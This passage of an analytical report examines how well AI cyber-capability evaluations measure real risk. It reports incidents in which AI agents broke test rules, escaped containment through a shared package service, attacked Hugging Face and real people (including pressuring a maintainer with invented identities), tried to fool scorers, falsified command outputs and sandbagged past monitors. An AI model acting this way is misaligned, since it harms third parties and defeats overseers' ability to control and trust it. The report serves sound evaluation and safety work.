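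ExploitGym deals with this by requiring a judge, itself an AI agent, to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. On an 898-task version, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, a success rate of 25%, but it used the intended flaw for only 157 of them, which lowers the rate to 17%. These figures come from jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Anthropic post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Counting only uses of the intended flaw is right for comparing models on a particular skill, but it leaves out successes that might worry a defender. Testers should publish both counts and say how many of the successes that didn't use the intended flaw relied on genuine flaws in the target and how many on faults in the test.

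### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to change the answer on every run. CVE-Bench now generates its secrets when a test starts, so remembering an old secret doesn't help a model, though it may still remember the method for obtaining one.

Fresh vulnerabilities protect against that too, but not for long. Once developers train models on text from late 2026, OpenAI's new set will have the same problem as the old one. Replacing it means waiting for researchers to disclose more flaws, building a working target for each, and accepting that some may be impossible to exploit. The tests are also expensive to run. Lee and Brumley paid an average of $204 per attempt with Mythos Preview, so five attempts at each of 20 flaws would cost about $20,400. Live competitions avoid some of the building work, but each happens only once, and its solutions will already be public by the time a tester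 can give the same challenges to next year's model.

Fresh tasks do not prevent a model from looking up answers, so testers may also have to cut off the internet. OpenAI ran ExploitGym offline, partly for this reason. But an attacker would have internet access, so offline testing can make a model look weaker than it would be in use. As a compromise, testers can run the test both ways and inspect the successes that appear only with internet access.

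Private programs last longer. SRE-Bench consists of 262 compiled programs that its designers made from 19 pieces of unpublished software. OpenAI counts a program as solved only if the model meets all six of its objectives. Programs made from the same source are likely to be similar, so the test contains less independent evidence than 262 suggests. The usual correction is

effective sample = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

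where n is the number of tasks, k is the average number per source and r is the correlation between results from the same source. If r were 0.5, 262 tasks would be worth only about 35 independent ones. Adding more versions of the same software would help much less than writing new software, which is the expensive part.

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Ding and Wu could audit CyberGym because its materials were available, and OpenAI could repair SEC-bench Pro because its grader was public. A private test needs an independent auditor with access to the tasks, but everyone given access could leak them.

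CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends transcript review, which is useful with any of these tests. It can reveal a downloaded walkthrough or an exploit aimed at the wrong flaw, neither of which shows up in a score. The main drawback is the time it takes. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from tests of OpenAI's o1, many of them dozens of pages long. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person 1,065 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. CAISI used an AI tool to find suspicious passages and had people confirm the successful cases. This is much faster, but the tool can miss things, so CAISI's rates are lower bounds.

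Recalled answers are harder to detect in a transcript than web searches, because a recalled fix may look exactly like one the model worked out itself. In *Recall, not reasoning* (2026), Compagna reports that some coding agents' security scores were too high partly because the agents had recalled published fixes. Astra's use of memory on ExploitBench was easy to spot because it exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. If Astra had remembered an exploit for the assigned flaw, the reviewers might have seen only a quick and competent solution. Transcript review is therefore a poor substitute for fresh tasks, though it is the best way to check whether the grading works.

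## What if the tested model breaks the rules or hides its ability?

Even if the grader has no accidental flaws, a test can go wrong because the model takes a shortcut that the rules forbid, acts on systems outside the test, or deliberately does worse than it could.

If a model takes a forbidden shortcut and the grader counts the result as a success, the score overstates the model's ability. If the tester catches the shortcut and records a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved the task properly if it had kept trying.

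Acting outside the test has no fixed effect on a model's score. A model that breaks into an unrelated company's servers may find nothing that helps with its task, so its score stays the same even though the break-in showed considerable ability. But the model may also find an answer there, or leave something behind that helps the next run.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, lowers a model's score. When a test unintentionally fails to draw out a model's full ability, testers can correct this with more tokens or better tools, but these may not help if the model is holding back. Sandbagging matters most when a developer is trying to rule out a capability.

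### How often models break the rules

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, measures how often models break the rules in AISI's own cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model takes it to reach its goal by a route the task should not allow. The label does not imply an intent to deceive. AISI used another language model to read the record of each run and flag breaches. That model may have missed some, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

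All five models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about ±3 percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. The models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for answers. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, but five models are too few to show much of a trend.

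These rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's flagged runs had ended in false successes that nobody noticed, its score would have been 14.1 percentage points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge the published results include no successful cheating. The main effect on AISI has therefore been lost time. However, AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

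Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for this review. Models did not reliably admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, can't replace checking what it did either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the breach in 40% of its cases.

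### AISI's incident of 28 July

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team examined all 122 runs and found that agents in 10 of them had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

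Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 cases, across 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the cases came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the 19 cases are not independent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

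AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's scope. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

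The incident also undermined the test as a measurement. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. A run that starts with another run's leftovers is not an independent attempt, so a success in it would overstate what the model could do alone.

Schneier (2026) read the prompt that AISI published and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules. AISI concedes that it had not told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid manipulating people.

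A later experiment partly supports Schneier. AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Much of what looks like rule-breaking may therefore reflect vague rules, although vague rules do not explain the last two cases. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI does not know how much this affected its actions.

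### The Hugging Face incident

Earlier that month, a test at OpenAI had led to a much larger incident. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could build exploits with the company's usual classifiers switched off. The agents had no direct internet access and were meant to work separately, but they could all install software through a shared internal package service.

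OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on their tasks exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, ran their own code on its production servers, and obtained some private data.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

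When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything, but the benchmark's paper led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's first account was partly right.

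The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym left out the check on how a model had obtained the flag. Any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. The score could therefore have been misleading whether or not an agent submitted the flag. An agent that cheated and submitted it would have received full marks, while one that helped to break into a real company and then submitted nothing would have scored zero.

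The instructions here were clearer than those in AISI's test. They told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Schneier's objection is therefore weaker in this case.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. If that is right, at least 269 tasks cannot be solved as intended, and OpenAI's models must have solved at least 70 of them in some other way that the grader would have counted as a success. The estimate may also be too high. Either way, a tester could let the model report that a task seems impossible,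 and reward correct reports.

OpenAI also found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join in. Testers need large budgets to avoid underestimating a model, but those who raise the budget should expect more rule-breaking and plan to review more transcripts.

Even the transcripts may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All appeared to be small trials that were easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. They had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. But OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

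### OpenAI's test with decoys

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the systems around its task. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching this decoy flag took about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The system card, published two days later, gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned task 1.3% of the time. If half of Sol's attacks had succeeded and the grader had wrongly accepted the decoy flags, Sol would have scored about 28% and looked much stronger than Astra.

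Astra's result of zero in the decoy test is encouraging, but the test used only two planted services, both in unusually hard hacking challenges. OpenAI warns that the result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. In AISI's simulation, which gave vaguer instructions, Astra went out of scope in 12% of runs. Astra also often reasoned during the decoy test about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model that suspects a trap may behave better than usual.

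A low rate of attempts can also matter at scale. If a model made no attempts in 500 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 60 in every 10,000 agents would attack something they shouldn't. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single agent that month started the message board that about 1,200 agents ended up using.

### What containment costs

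AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it. Cutting off that access removes forbidden shortcuts, but also tools and documentation that a model could legitimately use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access from its research test environments and later removed the package service from them. This made testing safer, but a low score from such an environment is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

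One compromise is to allow partial access, and AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges. Partial access still carries risk, because agents can attack any service they can reach. OpenAI's package service was a compromise of this kind, and agents escaped through it. Giving each run its own copy of the service would at least make it harder for agents to find one another's messages.

Another option is to simulate the outside world. In AISI's simulation, other language models invented the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real system. This is a good way to study whether a model stays within its limits, but a poor way to measure hacking skill, because an invented response cannot show that an exploit would work. Astra also sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation.

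Giving the model clearer instructions is an easier precaution. In early experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. But if such instructions also make the model more cautious within the task, its score will understate what it could do for a criminal, who would not tell it to be careful. Testers should measure how the instructions affect ability before relying on them.

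Live monitoring lets testers keep more access open if someone is ready to stop the run. AISI and OpenAI both acted late. The activity at AISI began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. At OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

Testers may also be wrong about how isolated a test is. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) discusses three incidents, reported by Anthropic, in which models reached real organisations' systems from an outside firm's CTF environment. The prompt had described the environment as an offline simulation, but the environment had live internet access. It is hard to blame a model for breaking rules when its instructions were wrong about the situation. Siddik recommends that testers list every network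 route, check each one before the run, and decide in advance who can pause the run.

### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in evaluations and evade even monitors built to catch this.

That is evidence that Astra can do this, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI has not reported that Astra hid its cyber skills unprompted, and AISI found no case of it sabotaging AI safety research without being asked. The closest unprompted behaviour was reported by Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Falsifying labels is deliberately bad work, but it does not involve concealing a skill. Apollo also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, because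 in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort, the model expressed awareness that it was being tested.

The Hugging Face incident offers some reassurance that the models involved were not hiding their ability, since their agents went to great lengths to pass. A future model might have a reason to hide its ability, for instance if it connected high scores with tighter restrictions on its use.

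Even a small chance of hiding limits how confidently a developer can rule a capability out. Suppose that a capable model solves a task with probability p on each honest attempt, and that there is a probability h that it holds back on every attempt. The chance that it fails all k attempts is

P(all fail) = h + (1 − h)(1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt and never hides its ability, sixteen attempts will miss that ability about 3% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the model hides its ability on every attempt, they will miss it about 8% of the time, and no number of extra attempts can bring that figure below 5%. More attempts would help if the model decided separately on each one whether to hold back, but a model with a lasting reason to hide its ability would probably do so every time.

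Nobody has a good estimate of h for any leading model. Since Astra can evade the monitors when told to underperform, their failure to flag anything is weak evidence that h is small. Testers need checks that do not depend on detecting the underperformance as it happens. They could look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks but solving harder ones of the same kind. They could also retrain the model briefly on correct solutions to other tasks and see whether its score rises more than so little training should explain.

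None of this casts doubt on OpenAI's verdict that Astra is at the Critical level, because holding back can only make a model look weaker. The risk is greatest for a model rated just below a threshold, because the case for lighter safeguards then depends on the model's failures in testing.

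## How closely do test environments resemble defended networks?

Test environments are simpler than the networks attackers face. They leave out obstacles that could stop a model, such as a security team, and opportunities it could use, such as an employee who clicks on a malicious link. A score can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it would be in a real attack.

Most tests leave out the beginning and end of an attack. In a CTF, the model can already reach the target, and the task ends when it finds the flag. AISI describes its first two cyber ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has access. The table lists the main omissions and which way each one biases the result.

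| Part of a real attack | What most tests do | How the omission makes the model look |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining first access | Start the model inside the network or next to the target | More dangerous |
| Deceiving people | Include no real users | Less dangerous |
| Avoiding detection | Ignore how much noise the model makes | More dangerous |
| Active defenders | Have nobody respond to alarms | More dangerous |
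| Clutter | Use a small, tidy network | Either |
| Cloud identity systems | Keep all logins on local servers | Either |
| Keeping lasting control | Stop at the first success | More dangerous |

In a test network without users, a model can't break in by deceiving people, which is one of the easiest methods. Models will try to deceive people when they can contact them, as an agent did with a software maintainer in AISI's July incident.

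Clutter means the old machines, forgotten accounts and stray passwords that build up in any large organisation. It can save an intruder a lot of work. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes an exercise in which its own team of hackers attacked a federal organisation. The team entered the Windows network by phishing (sending deceptive messages), found unsecured administrator credentials, and could then go almost anywhere. It also used the organisation's links with partners to enter another organisation. A tidy test network lacks these shortcuts. But clutter can also waste an intruder's time, because most of what the intruder finds leads nowhere.

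Cloud identity systems could also help or hinder a model. Many companies check logins through an outside service instead of their own servers. An intruder who steals a login session may be able to read a company's email without touching any of its machines, but the service may block a login from an unfamiliar place.

Lasting control matters to most serious attackers. A spy who wants to read a company's files for a year has to keep access through password changes and restarts. A model that captures one password and stops has not shown that it can do this.

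Detection probably has the largest effect, because a long attack gives defenders many chances. Suppose each step has a probability q of raising an alarm that someone acts on, independently of the other steps. The chance of finishing n steps without being stopped is

P(not stopped) = (1 − q)^n

A model that always completes a 32-step attack on an undefended range could do well or badly on a defended one, depending on a fairly small difference in how alert the defenders are. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being detected, the model has about a 72% chance of finishing the attack undetected. If the chance of detection at each step is 5%, that falls to about 19%.

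These omissions also interact. Real users log in, download files and send messages all day, which makes an intruder's activity harder to notice. If a tester added a security team to a network without users, almost any activity would stand out, and the model would look easier to catch than it would be on a real network.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step, 20-hour corporate range, has about 20 machines across four subnets (separate sections of the network). The designers arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain, so a model that completes one step always has another to find. The range has no defensive tools, and AISI does not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

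Cooling Tower, the industrial range, simulates the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. It has only seven steps, but models completed it later than The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and only a newer version of it later completed Cooling Tower. The number of steps therefore does not reliably indicate how hard a range is.

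The table gives AISI's results on these two ranges and on Zero Energy, which came later.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one interrupted run |
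| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The gap between the two models on The Last Ones may be due to chance. If they were equally good, ten runs each would still show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a much harder target. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Spanish-language news report, says the NCSC found no complete route to the goal, but relies on another outlet for this detail.

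Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the range, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system for controlling accounts and machines. Administrators have a dedicated workstation so they do not enter their passwords on ordinary computers. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software monitors the network for malicious activity.

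The model starts on a computer with hacking tools installed. It can send traffic to the network but has no login. Its goal is to take control of the research machines by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI gave the models no hints about how to do this.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model was therefore about 2.8 times as fast and cost about 40% as much. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models completed every run that AISI could count, so their results now differ only in time and cost.

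Besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

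No route was planted here, so these successes are more convincing than a success on The Last Ones, where the designers made sure that a path existed. Two models have now solved Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are good evidence that it lacked the ability, at least with AISI's setup and budget.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, but only against this one network.

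### How far the test fell short of a defended network

The most awkward caveat is that the range's router was misconfigured, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI's own review had missed the fault. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models in effect began "from a position of assumed compromise", though still without login credentials.

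Because the router was misconfigured, Zero Energy did not test whether the models could get in from outside. The mistake affects the rest of the attack much less, since the models still had to get from the internal services to the administrator's password hash. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so the shortcut was not wholly artificial. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models starting from both outside and inside it. Comparing the results should show how much the mistake helped the models.

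Several other conditions probably made the models look more dangerous:

- The security software was automated, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to incidents. Over a median run of 15.4 hours, a security team would have had plenty of time to act.
- AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder for an intruder to steal stored login secrets, which could have mattered in a test that ended with a password hash.
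- The machines had only the security updates available before September 2026. They were more than two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.
- The goal was narrow. The models did not have to steal research files, disrupt the company or keep their access.

Other conditions limited the models. AISI ran every test with the internet off, unlike its range tests in July, so the models could not look up documentation or download tools. The test environments had no users to deceive or old systems to exploit. AISI regards its findings as a minimum. It says a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

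The network was also small and entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud identity provider. AISI acknowledges that this is unusual today. A larger network might be harder for a model because there is more to search, or easier because there are more flaws.

Finally, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results do not apply to the public versions, which still have them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects this protection to be temporary. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can remove its safeguards. AISI has found that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so Haigh thinks they will probably reach comparable abilities during 2027.

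### Choosing tests from real attacks

No tester can include everything, so it helps to know which parts of an attack matter most. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's method for identifying them. It argues that the main risk from AI is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to require a lot of it. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. Tests should therefore concentrate on the stages that now hold attackers back.

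The method has four steps:

1. Collect typical attacks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other breaches. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and floods of traffic that knock a service offline. They gave priority to attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Find the bottlenecks. They divided each attack into stages, from researching the target to stealing data or doing damage. They then used detailed timelines of past breaches, and experts' estimates of relative cost, to find the stages that are hardest for attackers.
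3. Test the model on those stages. The tests should measure how far the model reduces the time and expertise needed, how often it succeeds, and how easily it could repeat the work on other targets.
4. Combine the results into a single score for how much the model lowers the cost of attacks.

A simple sum shows why the choice of stage matters. If stage i normally costs c_i and AI reduces that cost by a fraction r_i, then

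cost with AI = c_1(1 − r_1) + c_2(1 − r_2) + … + c_n(1 − r_n)

Suppose an attack costs $100,000: $60,000 to develop an exploit, $30,000 to move through the network undetected, and $10,000 to get in. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit by 90%, the whole attack costs $46,000. Moving undetected now accounts for about two-thirds of that, so it is the next skill to test. Cutting the cost of getting in by 90% would have reduced the original total by only 9%, even if the AI scored very well on tests of that skill.

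Adding up the costs of an attack's stages doesn't work when the attacker cannot complete one of them at any price. AI that supplies the missing skill then makes a new attack possible, which matters more than making an existing attack cheaper.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method with 50 private challenges from the firm now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hard ones. That score is long out of date, but their finding about test coverage is still useful. Testers had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), evading detection and keeping access after a break-in, though models showed significant potential in all three.

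The method is a good way to stop testers from choosing tests just because they are easy to run and grade. It also gives defenders an estimate of which attacks will get cheaper, which is more useful to them than the share of puzzles a model solved. But it cannot make a test environment realistic. A tester could correctly identify evasion as a bottleneck and then test it against outdated security software, with no defenders monitoring the network. The framework does call for realistic networks, simulated users and defences that respond, but testers still have to build them.

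Its reliance on past attacks is another weakness. Many of the recorded attempts were mundane, such as writing more persuasive fraudulent emails or looking up administrators' commands. They reflect what attackers thought the models of the time could do. Attacks that were too hard for anyone to try will not be in the records, even though a stronger model might make them practical. The researchers intend to keep updating their list of attacks, but this helps only after attackers have begun to use the new methods. The cost estimates are also subjective, as the researchers admit.

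### Tests with defences and on real systems

Some tests from 2026 include defences, mostly automated ones. The defences in OpenAI's EDR Evasion range stopped GPT-5.3-Codex from finishing by the intended route, whereas Zero Energy's security software did not stop either Astra model. The two tests used different networks and goals, so comparing their results does not show how much models improved at evading defences.

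Irregular's results suggest that models may be improving more slowly at evading detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that each test a particular skill. Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The similar evasion scores might also mean that about half of the evasion challenges are easy and the rest are beyond both models, in which case the scores could fail to reflect some progress.

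Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but Irregular might not have called Zero Energy fully hardened, because it lacked Credential Guard and recent updates. The two organisations also tested different kinds of system. What counts as hardened matters a good deal for OpenAI's Critical level.

AISI has also had several leading models look for weaknesses in a system that people use, its own research platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The attack chained five steps and did not require the victim to do anything. AISI reports that finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. Its engineers could follow the attack but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

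This is good evidence that the skills models show in ranges carry over to a system that nobody designed as a test. But the route began from an ordinary user's account, and finding a route is easier than following it while a security team tries to stop you. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a working company, Hugging Face, but about 700 of them took part, so the incident is weak evidence of what a single model can do against a defended network.

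Human defenders would be the most realistic active defence that AISI could add to its ranges, but they are expensive. If every run took the median time, one analyst would need about 185 hours to watch GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs and about 470 hours to watch GPT-6 Astra's eleven. Analysts would also learn what to look for as they watched, so the twelfth run would be a harder test than the first.

An AI defender could start each test afresh and would cost much less. The result would depend heavily on the defender's skill, so testers would have to use the same defender for every model they compared. A cheaper option is to record all the alerts in an undefended run and ask experienced analysts afterwards when they would have stepped in. This would give a rough idea of how far the model would have got, but it would probably make the model look easier to catch than it is, because the model might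 have acted more stealthily if there had been signs that someone was watching.

### Do undefended tests exaggerate the danger?

The differences between test environments and defended networks matter if the question is whether a model can defeat a well-run security team. The Astra models had many hours to experiment without interruption, and Irregular's evasion scores give some reason to think that defenders would have noticed them. Haigh likewise warns in Infosecurity Magazine that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

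Many organisations have no such team, though. Haigh says that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but that helps only if they react in time.

Even organisations that take security seriously may not react to an intrusion. CISA (2023) describes an exercise in which an organisation with mature defences never noticed the agency's hackers, even when they tried to provoke a response. In the 2024 exercise, the defenders noticed nothing throughout the first phase. An AI agent may be much noisier than a skilled human team, but this matters only if defenders are monitoring for intrusions. Two exercises cannot show how common this failure is, but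 they do show that having a security team does not guarantee detection.

Suppose that 60% of organisations would not respond to an attack in time, and that a model could break into half of these but only 5% of the others. It could break into 32% of all organisations. If it could not break into any of those that respond in time, the figure would fall only to 30%. Testing against active defenders would therefore barely change the estimated total number of victims. It would matter far more for banks or power companies, which are more likely to have a capable team and where a single break-in could do great damage.

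A second objection to treating these results as alarming is that real networks are often weak. If phishing and a stray password are enough to take over an organisation, human attackers can already do it, and a model's ability to break into a hardened network adds nothing. Against weak targets, AI mainly adds scale. At the median cost of $168 per run, an attacker with $100,000 could pay for nearly 600 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, without hiring 600 experts. This estimate excludes the cost of getting into each network and getting around the model's safeguards. It also assumes that other networks would take about as much work as Zero Energy, though weaker ones might take less.

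A developer therefore has to decide which targets its threshold covers before it adjusts for missing defenders. If the threshold covers organisations with a round-the-clock security team, success in a test without defenders is only weak evidence that a model has crossed it. If it covers attacks on thousands of small hospitals and local councils, the developer has much less reason to discount the result, because many of those networks may be easier to break into than the test environment.

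## Do evaluation results predict harm from real attackers?

A test has predictive validity if its results forecast what happens later. Cyber evaluations would have it if models with higher scores went on to cause or enable more harm. So far, evaluation results have correctly predicted that AI would become more useful to attackers, but they have been poor predictors of which attacks would increase and when.

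Even a perfectly accurate test of ability could fail to predict harm, because harm also depends on how often attackers use the model. For example, attackers might make only 50 attempts with a strong model that its developer limits to approved users, but 10,000 with a weaker model that anyone can download. If 40% of attempts succeed with the strong model and 2% with the weaker one, the strong model enables 20 break-ins and the weaker one 200. Developers also tend to put the tightest safeguards on the models with the highest scores, which can prevent the harm those scores predict. A comparison across models might therefore even show that higher scores go with less harm.

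Researchers lack almost all the data they would need to properly measure how well evaluation scores predict harm from real attackers. They would need scores for many models on the same test. For each model, they would also need to know who used it in attacks, how often those attackers failed, how much damage they did, and what they would have done without it.

The victim of an attack can see the commands arriving on its network but not the model that wrote them. Unusual speed may suggest automation, but it does not identify the model. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* cites a South Korean regulator's report of 40 hacking incidents at 37 financial companies over five weeks in autumn 2026. Nobody has established how many involved AI.

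Each developer can see only how people use its own models. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but it includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers. No developer can see what attackers do with models they run on their own computers.

Defences change too. Software companies use the same models to find and fix flaws, so a skill may be less useful to attackers by the time they get it.

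National statistics don't show whether evaluation results predict harm. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. In the year to August 2026 it dealt with 80, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The count fell by 61% while models improved faster than ever on AISI's tests. The fall isn't evidence that AI made Britain safer, because the count covers all attacks, with or without AI, and any change in how the NCSC classifies incidents would alter it. The count also stops just before the NCSC began to see more AI-assisted attacks.

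### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

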